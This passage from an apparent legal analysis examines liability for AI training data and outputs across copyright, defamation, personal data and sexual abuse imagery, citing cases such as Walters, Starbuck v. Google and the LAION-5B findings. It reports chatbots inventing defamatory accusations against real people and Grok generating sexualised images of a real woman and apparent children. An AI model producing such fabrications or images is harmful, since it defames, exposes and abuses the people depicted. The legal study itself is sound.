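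### Training in one country, selling in another

Courts normally judge copying under the law of the country where it happens. A developer could train a chatbot in Japan, where copyright owners cannot opt out, and sell it in France. A French novelist who had opted out would have no claim under French law for the copies made in Japan. If the training took place in the US, the novelist could sue there without registering the book first, because only American works must be registered before a suit. Without registration, though, the novelist could not get statutory damages and would have to prove an actual loss or the developer's profits from the copying.

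It is unclear how many developers would move for this reason, since electricity and computing equipment also affect where they train. In a report quoted by Kochetkov, the UK government was uncertain whether "reforms to copyright would secure significant investment". A domestic rule on training inputs changes nothing for companies that already train abroad unless it also applies to the finished model.

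Getty's appeal in London may decide whether UK law can reach AI models trained abroad. Getty dropped its claim over training largely because Stability had used servers in the US (RWK Goodman, 2025). Lewis Silkin (2025) describes the remaining claim, over the imported model weights, as a novel attempt to overcome the territorial limits of copyright law. The BPI, the trade body for British record companies, has intervened in the appeal, and the result will affect recordings as well as photographs.

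A win for Getty would probably still leave a large gap in liability, because its claim depends on importing the model. A customer in Leeds who uses a chatbot on an American server does not import the model. The ruling could therefore burden companies that publish their weights but not those that keep them abroad.

The AI Act is meant to close the gap by regulating access to the EU market. Recital 106 says that the duty to have a copyright policy should apply to every provider on that market, wherever the training took place. One objection is that a recital explains a law and cannot add a duty missing from its articles. Article 53 requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, which does not ordinarily govern copying in Texas. On a literal reading of Article 53, a company that trains in Texas could ignore opt-outs and still comply.

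That reading would defeat much of the article's purpose, since many of the largest models come from outside Europe. The EU also sets conditions for toys made abroad without claiming to govern foreign factories, but removing a set of novels from a finished model is harder than changing a toy part for one market. If other countries also set conditions for models trained abroad, their rules could conflict. India's proposed licence would not let copyright owners opt out, so a model trained lawfully in India could be unsaleable in Europe.

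The European Parliament wants EU copyright law itself to apply to foreign training, and wants to ban models that do not comply. Its resolution limits this to "the extent permitted under EU and international law". The threat of a ban would be powerful, but carrying it out would also deprive European users of the model.

Outputs raise fewer of these difficulties. If a chatbot shows a copied chapter to someone in Munich, a German court can apply German law to that copy wherever the company trained its model, and a company with German customers has a reason to obey. Under the Munich order against OpenAI, the company could move its servers to avoid the ban on storing the lyrics in Germany, but it would still have to keep the lyrics out of answers there.

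### What a small rightsholder can afford

Output-side liability is therefore easier to enforce for owners of famous works, who can find copies with simple prompts and sue in their own country. Film studios can pay for this themselves, while songwriters can rely on a collecting society such as GEMA. Output-side liability helps the author of an obscure novel much less, because a model may have been trained on the novel without ever reproducing it.

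Input-side rules cover that novel in principle, but proving a breach can cost far more than the book is worth. Getty told Tobitt that it had spent millions of pounds pursuing one provider, and that even well-resourced companies struggle without transparency rules. If a case costs $500,000 and each book is worth $3,000 in damages, at least 167 authors who were certain to win would have to share the costs to break even. The European Parliament's rule on costs would help those who won, but an author with an even chance of winning would still risk $500,000 to gain $3,000.

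Licensing does not remove the disadvantage. The U.S. Copyright Office, as Kochetkov quotes it, expects smaller owners to be "overlooked in licensing deals" or to receive poor terms. In an open letter hosted by the producers' society Procirep, supporters of the French bill hope that a presumption of use would give owners more leverage in negotiations, including through collective licensing. The presumption would more plausibly help a society representing 10,000 writers than a single writer, whose threat to sue a developer would still not be credible.

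A searchable record of training data and an organization that can sue on behalf of many rightsholders at once would help most small rightsholders more than a stricter standard of liability. The record would cost developers money to maintain, but each author could check it in minutes. Without it, the writer of a little-known book has to find out at their own expense whether they have a claim, and most will reasonably decide not to try.

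## Defamation, personal data and sexual abuse images

A copyright claim starts from an existing work, which a court can look for in the training data or compare with an output. A defamation claim may have no such source, because a chatbot can invent an accusation that appears nowhere in its training data. Images of child sexual abuse are illegal to possess whether or not anyone trains a model on them.

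### False statements from accurate data

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host with no connection to the case, of embezzling the group's money. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made up the accusation, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

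Better training data would probably not have prevented this. A model trained on thousands of accurate reports about embezzlement learns how such lawsuits are usually described, and it can name as the defendant someone whose name appears near the foundation's in other accurate texts. Removing falsehoods from the dataset makes a model less likely to repeat them, but the model can still invent others.

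A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the court found that a reader in Riehl's position, who had seen repeated warnings about errors, would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make things up. The court replied that accepting this argument would amount to strict liability, because a developer would have to pay for any mistake "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors". Walters also conceded that the answer had caused no actual damage.

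*Walters* is a poor guide to harder cases because the reader didn't believe the accusation and the claimant lost nothing. Goldman, a law professor, says that if warnings alone defeat these claims, no claimant will win. He also notes that judging negligence by industry standards favors OpenAI, which largely sets them.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger case. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, the company alleges that Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, included a false claim that the state's attorney general had sued it for deceptive practices. The company also alleges that none of the sources Google cited supported this claim. Customers cancelled contracts, and the company is seeking more than $100 million. A federal court sent the case back to the state courts in January 2026.

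Some false statements only slightly exaggerate a true document. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Sergii Grybniak of fraud in a crypto token sale, but the court found only that Grybniak had failed to register the sale, and the remaining claims were settled without any admission. Grybniak is suing Google and X because their AI systems allegedly generated statements that a federal court had found fraud. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counts these as the eighth and ninth AI libel claims in US courts and notes that newspapers often face the same kind of complaint.

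### After the victim complains

An American public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the defendant is a company, the person responsible for the publication must have had that state of mind. Nobody at Google reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, so actual malice is very hard to prove for a first mistake, but easier once the victim has complained.

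Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, first told Google in December 2023 that its Bard chatbot was making false claims about him. He wrote to the company's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His lawsuit concerns 22 later statements, made between 14 August and 17 October, including invented accusations of rape and invented criminal convictions. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused Google's request to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. She reasoned that the letters might have identified the same falsehoods and that the responsible employees might have read them and done nothing.

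That is a low bar, because Delaware courts ask at this stage only whether success is possible. Adams was equally lenient toward some stranger evidence. Starbuck says Google's AI admitted that it had told falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. A chatbot normally cannot access records of its other conversations or of its makers' motives, so it probably invented these admissions too. Starbuck had brought a similar suit against Meta, which settled in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser on AI bias.

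A complaint to the developer may therefore help a defamed politician more than a novelist whose copyright is infringed. Since *Cox v. Sony*, a company is not contributorily liable merely because it knows that its users infringe copyright. But a public figure suing for defamation has to prove what the company knew.

German courts will order a company to stop making a false statement without proof of fault. In September 2025, LG Hamburg (2025) considered a statement by xAI's Grok that the campaign group Campact got a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any, and xAI offered no evidence to the contrary. The court held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on Grok's account.

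The Munich ruling against Google, by a different chamber of the court that heard GEMA's case, gives much fuller reasons. Google's search box suggested adding the word for "scam" to a publisher's name, and the AI Overview then said the publisher was known for dubious practices. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about another business, did not mention the publisher. LG München I (2026) held that Google could not rely on the protections for hosts and search engines, because the overview made claims that none of the linked pages contained. If Google had been protected, the publisher would have had nobody to sue, since the owners of those pages had never made the accusation.

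Google argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The judges replied that the overview made sense on its own and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, and that it would be much less useful if everyone had to check it. Their reasoning is close to the opposite of that in *Walters*, although Riehl was an unusually wary reader. The court suggested that a company's duty to check might begin only when someone complains, but it did not need to decide this because the publisher had complained twice. Google says it will appeal, according to ASIS International.

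For defamation, it seems sensible to allow injunctions without proof of fault but to require fault for damages. The victim can get the statement stopped, and a developer that takes reasonable care does not have to pay damages whenever its model makes something up. But an injunction comes after people have read the statement, and Wolf River could not use one to recover its lost contracts.

### Does section 230 cover generated text?

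Section 230, the US immunity for services that carry other people's posts, applies to information that "another information content provider" supplied. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company whose model writes a sentence appears to fit that definition.

Christopher Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, says it will not protect content that ChatGPT itself generates, according to Reason. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, quoted in GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, when he said that generated poems and polemics go beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content". In Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, Starbuck's lawyer argues from the statute's text that a falsehood that existed nowhere before the chatbot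 produced it cannot be somebody else's information.

The argument for immunity is that a model only rearranges what other people wrote. Courts have protected algorithms that select and recommend posts as long as they treat all content alike, and the privacy lawyer Collin Walke told Fortune (2025) that he expected courts to extend the section as far as possible. Another suggestion is that the chatbot itself is the other content provider. This would leave the victim with no one to sue, and the law professor Eugene Volokh objects to immunity for AI libel on that ground.

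The few rulings so far concern tools added to social media. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) reports that a federal court in California let X keep its immunity when it used AI to moderate posts. The same court denied Meta immunity at an early stage of *Bouck v. Meta* because Meta's AI had allegedly helped write fraudulent advertisements. Meta still won because federal securities law overrode the claims, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog.

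The companies have been reluctant to test whether section 230 protects chatbots. OpenAI did not invoke it in *Walters*, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that the company saw no reason to risk a bad precedent in a case it could win on ordinary grounds. Google also did not rely on section 230 when it asked the court to dismiss Starbuck's case. A Senate bill to rule out immunity for AI companies failed after Senator Ted Cruz objected.

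Section 230 immunity will probably depend on who supplied the information in each sentence. Suppose a newspaper wrongly reports that a mayor took a bribe. If a chatbot quotes the report and links to it, the newspaper supplied the information, and section 230 may well apply. If the chatbot adds that the mayor went to prison, no one else supplied that claim, so section 230 probably would not cover it. This gives companies a reason to quote their sources word for word, whereas copyright law gives them a reason to paraphrase. Under Advocate General Szpunar's test, for instance, recognisable wording makes a summary of a news article unlawful.

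### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both training inputs and generated outputs. A developer needs a legal basis to collect and train on information about identifiable people, even if it is public. Once the model is running, people have the right to get inaccurate data about them corrected and, in some circumstances, to get data erased. Companies have no such rights, so the Munich publisher had to rely on German law.

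Whether the GDPR applies to the model itself depends on whether the weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models store none, because they contain only fragments of words and the relationships between them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took a stricter view in December 2024. Under its Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract a person's data directly from the model, and that a query could produce the data, even unintentionally. When assessing these risks, regulators have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

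This resembles the proposal by Cooper and colleagues to count text as memorised only if someone could realistically extract it. But the Board requires the risk to be insignificant for every person in the data, so a low average risk is not enough. If a developer trains a model on records about a million people and a few simple prompts reveal the phone numbers of ten of them, the model is not anonymous, even though the other 99.999% are safe. The test is harder to pass for a model with open weights because it comes without a filter.

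The Opinion then addresses the consequences of unlawful training. If the model still contains personal data and the company that trained it also uses it, regulators have to decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful too. A different company that deploys the model must first make appropriate checks, for example on where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous before deployment, the GDPR no longer applies to the model, and the earlier breach does not make its later operation unlawful.

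Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that nothing done to a finished model can cure infringement during training. The Board agrees that the original breach remains, and a regulator can still fine the developer for it, but the Board offers a way to make future use lawful. A developer that doesn't take it could lose the model. The Board says regulators may order the deletion of unlawfully used data or, where that is impossible and wider deletion would be proportionate, of the whole dataset or the model.

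Correcting a chatbot's false statements about a person is harder than the law allows for. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers about it only by blocking other information about the person as well. In 2025 noyb filed a complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had described as the murderer of two of his children. The false story correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

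A clerk can correct a date of birth in a database by changing one field. A language model may hold no date for an obscure person and produce a different one each time, so there is no stored date to correct. The developer would have to train it to give the right date, which puts more personal data into the model, or to decline to answer. Even when the model has learned a fact, an adjustment that fixes the answer to "When was she born?" may not fix "How old was she in 2010?" or the same question in Norwegian. Letting the chatbot look people up on the web is often a better remedy. ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer after it gained web search, though this does not show that the weights had changed.

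Regulators have had limited success in challenging training on personal data. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, accepting that Meta had a legitimate interest and that users could object. Neither decision settles the law for the rest of Europe.

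### Illegal images in LAION-5B

Possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in most countries, so the law applies before anyone trains a model on it. No licence or research exception lets an AI developer use it for training.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding sexual abuse images through LAION-5B, the public image dataset behind Stable Diffusion. The dataset contains links and captions, not the images themselves. Thiel could not lawfully download the images to check them, so he selected links that LAION's software had rated as very likely unsafe. He sent these to services that compare an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. He also searched for entries close to the confirmed matches. This produced 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. The true number was probably higher, because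 many links were already dead and fingerprint matching only detects known images.

LAION withdrew the dataset within days. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child protection organisations. Developers who had already downloaded the images were unaffected. Thiel recommended withdrawing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. Runway, which had published that version, took it off the model-sharing site Hugging Face, also in August 2024, but other people's copies stayed online.

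The suspected entries made up about one in 1.8 million of the total. Their small share is irrelevant here because the images harm the children in them each time someone copies or views them, whereas in a copyright case a developer might argue that such a small share contributed nothing to the model. The remedy is also unusually practical, because a developer can compare every file with the lists of known fingerprints before training, without having to judge parody or fair use. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of suspected images in data gathered for AI training and had removed them. Amazon said it had set its scanner to flag too much rather than too little.

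Under strict rules on possession, however, a developer may commit a crime by testing whether its model can generate abuse images. The UK government announced a law in November 2025 to let authorised testers run such tests.

### Lawful pictures, unlawful combinations

A model trained on no illegal images can still generate them. An image generator trained on pictures of astronauts and of horses can draw an astronaut riding a horse, though no such photograph exists. In the same way, a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and legal adult pornography can generate sexual abuse images.

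Developers can reduce this risk by leaving out one of the two. Stability AI removed most sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, which prevented many bad combinations without requiring the company to foresee each prompt. But users can teach an open-weight model the missing concept with a small number of pictures. A general rule against lawful nudity in training data would also affect medical illustration and art.

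Sometimes the material used to make a harmful image comes from the prompt. According to KQED, a South Carolina woman posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X on 2 January 2026. By the next day, her lawsuit says, Grok had used it to generate an image of her and posted the result publicly. This could have happened even if xAI had never trained on a picture of her. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days around that time, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

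### Rules on products and on publication

The EU responded by banning the product. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited placing on the market, putting into service or using a system that generates realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with turnover above €500 million.

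According to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026), providers may not put a system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection. This is narrower than a ban on any image generator that someone could misuse, which the wording might seem to impose if read literally. The rule still lets a regulator act against an app with no safeguards before identifying any victim. What counts as adequate remains open, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. For open-weight models, the main question for the guidelines is whether a safeguard counts if users can easily remove it.

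The software also cannot detect consent. An actor and a stranger may submit identical requests for a nude picture of the actor. A provider facing a fine of 7% of turnover will probably refuse both, unless it can verify who is asking. A small amount of such over-removal seems acceptable here, because few people need a realistic generated nude of a real person and the harm to those depicted without consent is severe.

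The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, focuses on publication. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

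The Act does not regulate training data or require image generators to have safeguards. It is unclear how a crime of knowing publication would apply to a chatbot that posts the image itself. The removal process has some of the features that led hosts to delete lawful material under the DMCA. It sets a short deadline of two days, provides no counter-notice, and lacks even the DMCA's weak penalty for false claims. A politician could use it against an embarrassing but genuine news photograph by claiming that the photograph is an intimate image. For actual victims, however, two days is already a long time.

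### Data, combination and context

Whether it is better to regulate training data or outputs depends on what makes the material harmful. Every copy of a photograph of sexual abuse is harmful, so the law can forbid developers to hold one regardless of the model they train. Copyright law can also restrict the copies developers hold, but a licence can make an infringing copy of a novel lawful. A rule on training data can therefore set a price for using the novel, but it must prohibit abuse images.

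When the harm comes from combining lawful material, controls on data would make the developer give up useful data to prevent a few of its uses. A duty to test the finished product and block the dangerous combination is less burdensome, and it applies even when the user supplies the photograph.

Other harms depend on facts that appear in neither the dataset nor the answer. A doctor's home address may be lawful to print in a local directory, useful to a courier and dangerous if a stalker gets it. Whether a sentence is defamatory can depend on whether it is true, which the company may be unable to check until the victim complains. Even a complaint may not resolve the problem, as Starbuck had been complaining for 22 months when he sued. For these harms, an accessible complaints process and a duty to act on complaints will often protect victims better than stricter rules on training, provided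 the company can stop the model from repeating the harmful output.
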